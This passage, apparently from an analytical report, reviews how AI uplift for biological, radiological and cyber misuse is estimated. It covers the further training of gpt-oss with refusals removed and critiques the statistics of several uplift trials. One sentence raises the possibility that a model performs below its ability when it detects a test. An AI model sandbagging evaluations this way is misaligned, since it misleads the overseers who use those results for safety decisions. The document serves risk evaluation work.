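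In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The further-trained version beat o3 by one point on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and scored below it on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four SecureBio tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The further-trained version was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the version that OpenAI planned to release.

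Further training made little difference in cybersecurity. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the further-trained version improved so little that the gain could be chance, and it remained three points behind o3. Wallace and colleagues report some success on the cyber ranges with hints, while OpenAI's model card lists none, possibly because the researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card covers the released one.

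This result is less reassuring because many of the cybersecurity failures had little to do with computer security. The model misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools, or gave up too soon and guessed. METR classes giving up early with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. Wallace and colleagues respond that the model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so they weren't surprised that more training in cybersecurity added little. They also tried other methods, none of which added more than four points. That is reasonable evidence that OpenAI had no easy improvement available, but another team might find one.

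OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the further-trained versions did not reach High capability in either field. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This finding and the comparison with other open-weight models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

### Objections to the study

METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods before release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It considers five of the urgent ones implemented, including one to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability. In the sixth, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

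Without the thresholds, outsiders can't check the conclusion, and a different choice of threshold could change it. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63 percent, but none beat the 80 percent scored by combining the experts' most common answers. METR notes that o3 had already passed expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

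The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI didn't ask it to consider a better-funded group, such as a biology company that retrains the model for its own research and publishes the result for others to build on.

OpenAI also gave its own model further training before comparing it with rivals that had received none. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what the rivals could do. The mismatch makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the claim that the release added little. A more serious problem is that the claim depends on which other models are available. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study and helped OpenAI argue that gpt-oss was not a significant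 advance. Every developer could make the same argument by pointing to the release before its own. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single one is a large step.

An attacker can also use several models together. One reviewer proposed measuring how far an open-weight model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refuse its proxy questions, so the test would provide little information about requests that are actually malicious. That is a fair reason not to run the test, but the danger from combining models remains unmeasured.

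"Worst case" is also too strong a description of the results. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they may not have reached the model's maximum ability. Their scores show what one expert team achieved before the release date, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep trying with later methods.

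## What uplift means and how a trial estimates it

A model's own score can't measure uplift, however much effort testers put into elicitation. Uplift is the difference between how well a person does with the model and how well the same person would have done without it, and researchers can never observe both. Someone who has just repaired an engine with a model's help now knows how to do it, so a second attempt without the model wouldn't show how the first would have gone.

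Researchers therefore compare groups. Suppose 200 car owners have to repair the same fault, and a coin toss decides which of them get a model. Some owners are handier or more patient than others, but the coin tends to spread these people evenly between the groups. The owners without the model then show roughly how the others would have done without it, and the average uplift is approximately

success rate with the model − success rate without it

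If the owners could choose whether to use the model, the keenest mechanics among them might all choose it, and the effect of their skill would look like an effect of the model. A study that assigns the owners at random instead is called a randomised controlled trial.

The result is an average, so it can hide large differences between people. If a model does nothing for nine people in ten but raises the tenth person's chance of success from zero to 50 percent, the average uplift is only five percentage points.

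The word "uplift" also implies that the model helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, prefers the term "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. It also notes that organisations use "uplift" differently. RAND has used it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Security Institute for help to people who want to cause harm, and OpenAI occasionally for the improvement from one version of a model to the next.

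### Compared with what, and for whom

Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete a task with no help, 30 percent with the internet, 40 percent with the internet and last year's models, and 45 percent with the internet and a new model. The new model's uplift is 35, 15 or 5 percentage points, depending on what the control arm can use. All three figures are correct, but the 35-point figure is the least useful because hardly anyone works with no help. The 15-point figure shows how far language models have changed what novices with internet access can do, and the 5-point figure shows what one more release would add.

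For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and other fields. Some control arms in those trials had only basic internet search, while others had human experts or other software. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem when the baseline keeps moving. If each new model adds five points over the previous one, six releases could add 30 points without any single trial measuring more than five.

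The estimate also depends on who takes part. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they choose stand-ins. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon chose participants for a trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The chemistry participants needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have a degree in it. Someone with no background may be unable to use a model's advice, and someone who would succeed 95 times in 100 without the model can gain at most five percentage points. A trial of one group is therefore weak evidence about the other.

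### Making a plan and improving one

A person can use a model to write a plan from scratch or to improve an existing one. Gupta and colleagues call the benefits of these two uses generative and revisionist uplift, and they designed their trial to estimate both. One group wrote attack plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Another group planned only without the model, and a third planned with it from the start. To estimate generative uplift, the researchers compared the third group's plans with all the plans written without the model. To estimate revisionist uplift, they compared the first group's revised plans with its originals.

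In at least one of the four fields, Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant changes in opposite directions for the two kinds of uplift, so a trial that measured only one kind would have been misleading.

The revisionist estimate can't separate the model's effect from that of the extra day, because no group revised its plans without the model. Suppose plans averaged four marks out of ten on the first day and six after revision. If a second day with only a search engine would have raised them to five, the model added one mark and the extra day added the other. Having some of the control group revise their plans without the model would measure the extra day's effect.

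Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if the model improves the same measure in both comparisons. This protects against false alarms, but it would exclude a model that helped a great deal with new plans and not at all with old ones, even though an attacker might need help only with new plans.

### Differences, ratios and odds

Once a trial has a success rate for each group, researchers can express the gap between them in several ways. Call the rate with the model *p*₁ and the rate without it *p*₀. Then

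difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The term "risk" comes from medicine, where it usually means the chance of an illness. Here it means the chance of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75 percent chance of success means odds of three to one.

| Without the model | With the model | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
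|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 75% | 45 points | 2.5 | 7.0 |

In both cases, the model makes people 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Among 1,000 people who tried, it would produce 15 extra successes in the first case and 450 in the second. The ratio alone doesn't show this difference. Even the smaller increase could matter a great deal if each success were a catastrophe.

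Risk ratios also have a ceiling. If 30 percent of the control arm succeeds, the ratio can't exceed 3.3 even if everyone with the model succeeds, and if 60 percent does, it can't exceed 1.7. An easy task therefore guarantees a small ratio. On a very hard task, the ratio is unstable because few people succeed. If the arms are the same size, three successes with the model and one in the control arm give a ratio of three, but one more success in the control arm would halve it. If no one in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

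The odds ratio has no such ceiling, which is one reason statisticians use it. But readers easily mistake it for a risk ratio. The odds ratio of seven in the second row of the table doesn't mean that people with the model were seven times as likely to succeed.

### Marks are not probabilities

In many trials, participants write a plan and experts mark it. If plans average 40 percent without a model and 80 percent with one, the average mark doubles, but this doesn't mean that the better plans are twice as likely to work.

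Suppose a plan has ten essential steps and is scored by the share of steps that are correct. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, plans that average 40 percent have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being entirely correct, and plans that average 80 percent have about a 1 in 9 chance. Doubling the average score therefore makes an entirely correct plan about 1,000 times as likely.

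The ratio also depends on how generous the marking scheme is. If examiners added 50 marks to a 100-mark test and everyone earned them, scores of 40 and 80 would become 90 and 130, and the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.4, although nobody's plan had changed. Thresholds that require scores to rise by some multiple, like the fivefold one that Ho and Berg criticised, have this problem.

Gupta and colleagues had experts rate accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales, and separately estimate the probability that each stage, and the attack as a whole, would succeed. They count a gain as material if it is an absolute difference of at least a tenth of the scale's range. The probabilities are opinions, since nobody carried out any of the plans. The researchers accept this as an unavoidable limit of such work.

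### Why a trial can miss a real effect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention, researchers have detected an effect when the result is statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. For 80 percent power at that threshold, each group needs roughly

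n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people. To detect a rise from 30 to 75 percent, this gives about 16 people per group, and more exact methods add a few. To detect a rise from 1 to 2.5 percent, it gives about 1,200.

Few trials are that large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial of the median size, split evenly, would have 55 people in each group. If the true success rates were 1 and 2.5 percent, about one in seven trials of that size would have no successes in either group.

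A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore not evidence that the model has no effect. Suppose 11 of 55 people succeed with a model and 6 of 55 succeed without it. The difference is nine percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about four points worse to 22 points better. The trial hasn't shown that the model helps, but it hasn't ruled out a large benefit. To claim that a model makes no important difference, researchers have to say in advance how large an effect would be important and then show that the whole interval falls below that size.

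Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 55 people per group and success rates like these, a difference has to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. If the true uplift were nine points, every significant result in the model's favour would overstate it by about 40% or more.

For new claims about what AI causes, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5 percent instead of the usual 5 percent, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Keeping 80 percent power at the stricter threshold takes about 70 percent more people. The paper also warns that a trial with 30 people per group has less than 20 percent power to detect a moderate effect (0.4 standard deviations). The power is about 10 percent at the 0.5 percent threshold but about a third at the 5 percent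 threshold, so the warning is correct only for the stricter one.

The stricter rule is better suited to claims that AI makes workers more productive than to tests for dangerous capabilities, where missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm. The guidelines partly address this because they recommend reporting the size of the effect and its confidence interval instead of labeling it "significant" or "non-significant".

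### What to count as success

An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures. Final success, such as a working product at the end of a laboratory task, is closest to what an attacker would need. But it may be so rare that the trial has little statistical power, and it doesn't distinguish someone who failed at the last step from someone who never started.

Counting intermediate steps gives researchers more data and shows where people get stuck. But comparisons at later steps can mislead, because random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. Suppose 80 of 100 people pass the first step with a model and 40 of 100 pass it without one. The 40 are probably the most able people in their group, while the 80 include many weaker ones. If half of each go on to pass the second step, the model may appear useless at that step, even though it could have helped the weaker people pass.

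After a pilot with ten volunteers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that a task be divided into segments that every participant can attempt, even after failing an earlier one. This keeps the groups comparable, but researchers still have to record how many people would have finished without being moved past a failed segment, because an attacker who fails a step has nobody to supply the missing result.

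Completion time can show a benefit even when both groups succeed equally often. But if success rates differ, comparing average times among those who finish can be misleading. Suppose 20 people attempt a task without a model. Ten finish, in four days on average, and ten fail. With the model, the same ten would finish in three days on average, and the other ten in eight. The average among those who finish rises from four days to five and a half, so the model seems to slow people down even though it helped all 20.

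Measuring more outcomes makes a false positive more likely. A trial with 12 independent outcomes has a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent threshold, even if the model has no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers name one main outcome before they start.

A trial can't show much uplift if most people succeed without the model, so Romero-Severson and colleagues want tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can finish. Such tasks are hard to find, so they suggest adding obstacles, such as a time limit or mislabelled samples, to ordinary tasks. But researchers who adjust a task until the control arm fails have partly chosen the risk ratio themselves, and the obstacles may not resemble those an attacker would face.

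### What goes wrong in trials of AI

Drug trials have had most of these problems for decades. Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who described other problems that are new or worse with language models. Only 16 of the 53 people they approached took part, and only one of them worked at an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

A trial can underestimate uplift if people in the control arm use a model anyway. A control patient in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug, as one interviewee pointed out, but anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. Suppose using a model raises the success rate from 30 to 75 percent, but a fifth of the control arm secretly uses it and a fifth of the model arm never does. Then 39 percent of the control arm and 66 percent of the model arm will succeed, and the trial will measure a difference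 of 27 points instead of 45.

Dropping participants who cheat can leave groups that are no longer comparable, because those who cheat may be more determined than the rest, or more badly stuck. Researchers therefore usually use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. It estimates the effect of being offered the model. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers can divide the difference in results between the groups by the difference in the share of each group that used the model. Here 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other used it, so dividing the 27-point difference by 0.6 gives the original 45 points. This works only if the assignment affects people's results solely through their use of the model, and if the researchers know who used it. To prevent or detect cheating, interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked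 websites and an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants could admit to cheating without penalty. Paying people for success makes them try as hard as a real attacker might, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

A model can change during a study. An interviewee who was designing a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at the same point in their work, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a mixture of two models. If participants start in different weeks, some get a more helpful model than others. Researchers can avoid this only if the developer agrees to keep one version available.

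**Participants know which group they are in.** Researchers have no placebo for a chatbot. Members of the control group may get discouraged and give up, which exaggerates the uplift, or work harder to prove that they don't need a model, which understates it. Researchers can still hide the group assignments from the people who grade the work, as Gupta and colleagues did. A user's confidence in the model may also be part of its real effect, since an attacker would know about the model too. Paskov and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide whether to treat participants' expectations as an error or as part of what they are measuring.

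**Unequal skill with models.** One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure participants' skill with models beforehand and balance it between the groups, which makes the comparison fairer. They can also train everyone, but then the result applies to trained users. Another interviewee complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with a model today from how well they would do after several years of learning to use such models.

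A trial's results can be out of date by the time they are published, and repeating the trial on a new model requires new participants, while rerunning a benchmark takes a few hours. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a 2026 proposal for measuring harmful uplift, recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together. If a later model does much better alone on the same tasks, readers have some reason to think that the old trial now understates the uplift. They can't calculate by how much, because Zhang and colleagues found that novices using a model often fail to match what it can do alone.

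### Testing a hypothesis or describing behaviour

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They say researchers should instead record in detail what people do with a model, including the number and type of mistakes at each step, and treat these observations as being as important as the success rates.

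In their pilot, an early version of the set-up used a model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Counting successes would not have revealed this error. The observation also suggested that, as a safeguard, developers could have models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment.

The argument against testing is weaker. Trials assign people at random because people differ, and those differences make a trial larger and more expensive but don't make it meaningless. Describing what volunteers do with a model also requires a comparison, because they may make many mistakes, and only a control arm can show whether they would have made fewer without the model.

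Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the size of a descriptive study. If a determined attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up on the model after a failure, the group with the model should have about 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that occur about 1 percent of the time. The rule uses the chance of giving up as the chance of success, but the two need not be related. Even if the success rate is 1 percent, a group of 100 has only a 63 percent chance of including at least one success. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300 people.

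Much of the disagreement is about what the results are for. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. Developers do need one when they decide whether a model has reached a level that requires stronger safeguards, and they have to base it on an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty. A trial large enough to provide that estimate can also collect descriptive evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting screen recordings, chat logs and interviews alongside the main outcome. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves propose running a few large studies to find out where models help, then using the findings to design tests that don't need human participants.

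## Trials in which people write plans or answer questions

In most uplift trials, participants only write a plan, which experts mark, or answer questions from an existing test. These trials are cheaper and safer than laboratory work, but they don't test whether a beginner could do that work.

### The trials of 2024

RAND and OpenAI ran the best-known early trials, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Gupta and colleagues summarise both in a comparison of earlier studies. RAND randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The difference in the plans' viability had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time.

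But the trial had only 15 cells. Even if all of them took part in the comparison, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations, enough to lift an average cell above more than 90 percent of the cells without a model. The cells also used models from the summer of 2023. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists the RAND result beside GPT-4o, but the cells can't have used that model because it came out in 2024.

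OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had 100 participants, half of them experts and half students. People with the model did slightly better, but the gains were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. If half of each group had the model, each comparison was between two groups of 25, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The correction raises that figure. Both trials are evidence against a very large benefit from the models of 2023, but they provide little evidence about smaller benefits and no direct evidence about current models.

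### Anthropic's planning trials

The 2025 trial of weapon-acquisition plans that Ho and Berg criticised had eight to ten people in each group. The group with only the internet averaged 25 percent. The average score was 2.53 times as high in the group with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high in the group with Claude Sonnet 4, which implies averages of about 63 and 42 percent.

These are large gains in marks, but the ratios are imprecise because they depend on the average of a control arm of only nine people. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 20 points, that average will typically be off by about seven points. Opus 4's ratio would be just under 2 if the control arm's true average were 32 percent instead of 25, and 3.5 if it were 18 percent. According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic reported the ratios without a statistical test.

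Anthropic has since run trials with experts, because its threshold for the most severe biological risks concerns teams that already have expertise. Anterola and colleagues report that Opus 4 raised the experts' protocol scores 1.82-fold and that Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, raised them 1.97-fold. The Opus 4.5 result was just below the 2-fold threshold that Anthropic had set in advance.

A trial of this kind can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. If each group had ten people whose scores varied by about 40 percent of the average, the 95 percent confidence interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.8. Distinguishing 1.97 from 2 would take more than 5,000 people per group. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals and that outsiders can't repeat the trials.

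The rise did not continue in the 2026 results. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues think this could be noise. They also suggest that a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test, in which case the lower result would be weak evidence of what it can do. For Claude Mythos Preview, they report that no single plan was "both highly uplifted and likely to succeed". This finding is more relevant to an attack than an average is, since one excellent plan could be more dangerous than ten slightly better ones. But a small trial may easily miss a rare excellent plan.

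### Novices with models on eight sets of biology tasks

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, published a study that mostly scored novices on correct answers rather than on plans. It used eight sets of biology tasks and two separate groups of novices.

Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program in Python, did the two sets of coding tasks. Most of them did one task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. People with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the answers. The time limit was 90 minutes per question in four of the sets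 and 13 hours for the longest task.

The paper's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates how much more often they were right. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, about three and a half times as high. If the control rate is 5 percent, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12 to 27 percent with models, so even the low end is more than double the control rate.

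The benefit varied from one task to another.

| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA design, by writing code | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets, the exception being the long design task. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the main scientific paper on the subject for that task, and they suspect that this removed the hardest part of the work, finding the paper. If so, models help novices more with finding and sorting information than with applying a source they already have. The evidence for this is weak, because it is a single result and there were only about 15 people per task.

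Models also didn't help with the coding task on DNA suppliers' screening, on which both groups scored zero. In Liu and colleagues' tests, several models scored above zero on this task without human help.

### How far ten people can stand for novices in general

The ten participants gave several hundred answers, enough to measure their own improvement fairly well. But these answers are much weaker evidence about novices in general than they would be if each had come from a different person, because one participant who was unusually good at questioning models would supply about a tenth of the data.

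The ten were also not a random sample. They reported their own backgrounds. Some participants in the study had experience of testing language models, and one person working without a model mentions, in notes on a LAB-Bench question, drawing on past laboratory work, which fits poorly with the definition of a novice.

Because participants alternated between conditions, each person served as their own control. But what someone learned from a model on Monday could help with a question on Tuesday, when they had only the internet, and the measured uplift would then be too small. It would be too large if people put less effort into working without a model because they knew they would have one again for the next task. This may have happened, and in their notes from the control condition, participants complained several times that a model would have made the question easier. They earned an hourly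 wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but also less reason to persist than an attacker would have.

The size of the effect depends on the formats the study took from existing tests. Three of the sets use all-or-nothing scoring, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where novices with models got 5.4 times as many questions right as novices without. If each question has five statements and mistakes are independent, the control score of 5 percent corresponds to judging about 55 percent of statements correctly, barely better than chance, and the score with models corresponds to about 77 percent. By that measure, novices with models were only 1.4 times as accurate.

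Zhang and colleagues also checked this by counting how many selections a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. Novices with models were closer on every test of this type, each time the researchers recorded their progress. So the scoring rule inflates the ratio, but the benefit also appears without it.

### Comparing novices with experts

Novices with language models also beat the experts' average on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22.2 percent, and 41.3 percent on the questions about human pathogens, where experts averaged 31.0 percent. Experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3 percent.

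The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The scores of novices without models stayed largely flat as they worked, so the extra time can't explain why novices with models did so much better. But the scores of novices with models kept rising on several tests. The experts might also have gained from another hour, and many would have gained from using a model, which the rules didn't allow.

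The novices' lead in virology could also be due to chance. It was five and a half points, and even if novices with models gave 120 answers to that test, their score would have a margin of error of about eight points in either direction. The result supports the claim that novices with models can do about as well on these questions as hurried experts without them. It doesn't show that the novices have acquired an expert's skill, since experts can also work on problems that nobody has written down as a list of statements.

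### Why models often did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who had models to help them.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

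Participants would have scored almost twice as high on the molecular biology questions if they had simply copied the best model's answers. But they couldn't have known which model was best, and the researchers identified it only afterwards. The average model is a fairer comparison, and it did about as well as the novices on human pathogens.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, appears to be an exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model especially helps with such questions. But participants attempted only 18 of them, so a score of 27.8 percent means five right answers, and the best model's score means about four. Some participants also found the questions online.

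Part of the gap probably comes from how people used the models. Of the participants with models, 83 percent said they checked what a model told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. People who can't judge the subject may replace a right answer with a wrong one when they check it. Participants could also lose marks by wording their questions poorly. One complained that a model looked for the best answer instead of every correct answer, and under all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete answer gets no marks.

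If participants scored lower than the models only because they lacked practice, then the models' own scores indicate how well future users could do, and the trial understates the potential uplift. But participants didn't have to work out what to ask. Someone planning an attack would, and might fall even further behind the model. The trial's results don't show which effect is larger.

Novices also couldn't tell when they were right. When novices using models said they were 100 percent confident, they scored about 45 percent on average, compared with about 35 percent for those without models. Models made people more accurate and more confident, but people using them were still badly overconfident. In real work, a beginner this overconfident would often go ahead with a wrong answer.

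Zhang and colleagues draw two conclusions that go beyond this evidence. They suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but participants never did any physical work. They also report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That figure comes from software that searched participants' written reflections, and the instructions for those reflections didn't ask about safeguards. The same analysis recorded model refusals for 22 percent of the control group, who were not supposed to use a model. Most of the questions were also about ordinary science, which models have little reason to refuse.

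### More than 500 attack plans, marked by experts

Researchers need experts to judge a whole plan, because answer keys exist only for questions that someone has already solved. A July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights used 67 such experts. It tested a model before its release and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. In each field, about 45 people planned without the model and then revised their plans with it, about 45 worked only without it, and 35 to 49 had it from the start. The first day lasted six hours and the second four. Everyone in a field worked from the same scenario, with a fixed budget and a description of the attacker they were to imagine being. The researchers call the trial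 randomised, but when describing how they formed the groups, they say only that they tried to balance people's experience with language models.

Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security marked each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Another expert joined when the marks were far apart. The researchers told the experts to judge each stage as if the earlier stages had succeeded, so that one early mistake wouldn't lower the marks for every later stage. They also told them not to penalise brevity if the writer seemed able to fill in the details.

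Hiding the groups from the experts may not have worked completely. Staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans, but they couldn't remove a model's style. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models wrote longer responses with more step-by-step lists. An expert could guess the group from these differences, or give a fuller list more credit for completeness than it deserved.

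The experts also disagreed about how dangerous the plans were, even though they answered the same questions about the same plans. For biological plans written or revised with the model, the technical experts put the average chance of delivering a weapon at 7 percent and the chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent. The security specialists put them at 25 percent and about 20 percent. Gupta and colleagues use the lower estimate when they judge whether a plan is reliable enough to be a concern. Using the higher one would make the biological plans look several times more dangerous.

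### Why only one field passed

Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it appears on the same measure for both new and revised plans, and each gain is statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures. The radiological plans met this standard, but the biological, nuclear and chemical plans did not. In the chemical field, the security specialists' marks for revised plans came close to the threshold, but the technical marks didn't improve.

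Requiring both gains makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect. If a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect in each of two independent comparisons, it has only a 64 percent chance of detecting it in both. Correcting for multiple measures reduces that chance further. With groups of this size and a correction for 25 measures, the comparison of new plans could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger.

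The rule also can't detect an important change in a small probability. Technical experts gave new biological plans written with the model a 7 percent chance of delivering a weapon. The rule requires a gain of ten percentage points, so these plans would have failed on that measure even if the experts had given the control arm's plans no chance at all. They could still have passed on other measures, such as accuracy and completeness, which gives the finding of no material uplift in biology some weight. But the finding doesn't rule out that the model doubles or triples a small chance of success.

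The radiological result also needs care, because Gupta and colleagues describe a significant technical gain for new plans but not a matching gain for revised ones, which their rule also requires. In their summary table, the result is only slightly above the threshold. The radiological plans also passed a separate reliability test, which compares experts' estimates of the chance of delivery with the share of past plots that led to a release. The experts' estimate was 23 percent, and the threshold was 7 percent, based on three releases in 42 known plots. The threshold for biology was 26 percent, so the same plans would have failed there.

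The trial justifies treating radiological planning as the most likely area of uplift for this model, but not calling the model harmless in the other three fields. Amazon treated radiological planning this way, and reports that the model no longer passed the thresholds after changes to its training and content filters.

### A trial with no control arm

Reflection AI compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, rather than with the internet. Ten people used each model. None had studied science or had more than an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan related to a biological weapon, using only the model. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, with extra credit for getting further through the sequence of stages.

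The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85 percent of the group's points, and without that person the group's average would be 1.1. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3.

Reflection AI mainly wanted to know whether Beam is more helpful than Kimi K3, and the trial offers weak evidence that it isn't. The company also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't show that because it had no control arm. The participant who scored 56 might have done as well with a search engine, or might have scored zero.

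Zero scores across a small group are also weaker evidence than they look that novices can't write a good plan with Beam. If one novice in ten could, a group of ten would still have a 35 percent chance of including none who could. Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. A single expert applied the marking scheme, so the results don't show how far another expert would have agreed.

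### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

The size of an uplift ratio depends on how it is calculated, so the 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' study does not necessarily show more uplift than Anthropic's 2.53. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the same set of answers puts the novices' gain at a risk ratio of 5.4, an odds ratio of 7.1, or a ratio of 1.4 when counted by statement.

The trials also differ in who took part, how the work was marked and how well the control group did. Comparing two models properly would require similar participants, the same tasks and the same marking scheme. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 come closest to this, but the groups were very small.

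| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Result | Obstacle to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet only | No significant difference | Could detect only very large effects |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet only | Small gains, not significant | Small groups and an old model |
| Anthropic, acquisition plans, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Internet only | 2.53 (Opus 4), 1.70 (Sonnet 4) | Ratio of average marks from very small groups |
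| Anthropic, expert trials | Experts | Experts without the model | 1.82 (Opus 4), 1.97 (Opus 4.5) | Skilled participants and no confidence intervals |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 novices on questions, 47 on coding | Internet only | 4.16 | Odds ratio, partly from all-or-nothing questions |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with limited training | Internet only | Material uplift in one field of four | Pass-or-fail rule instead of a ratio |
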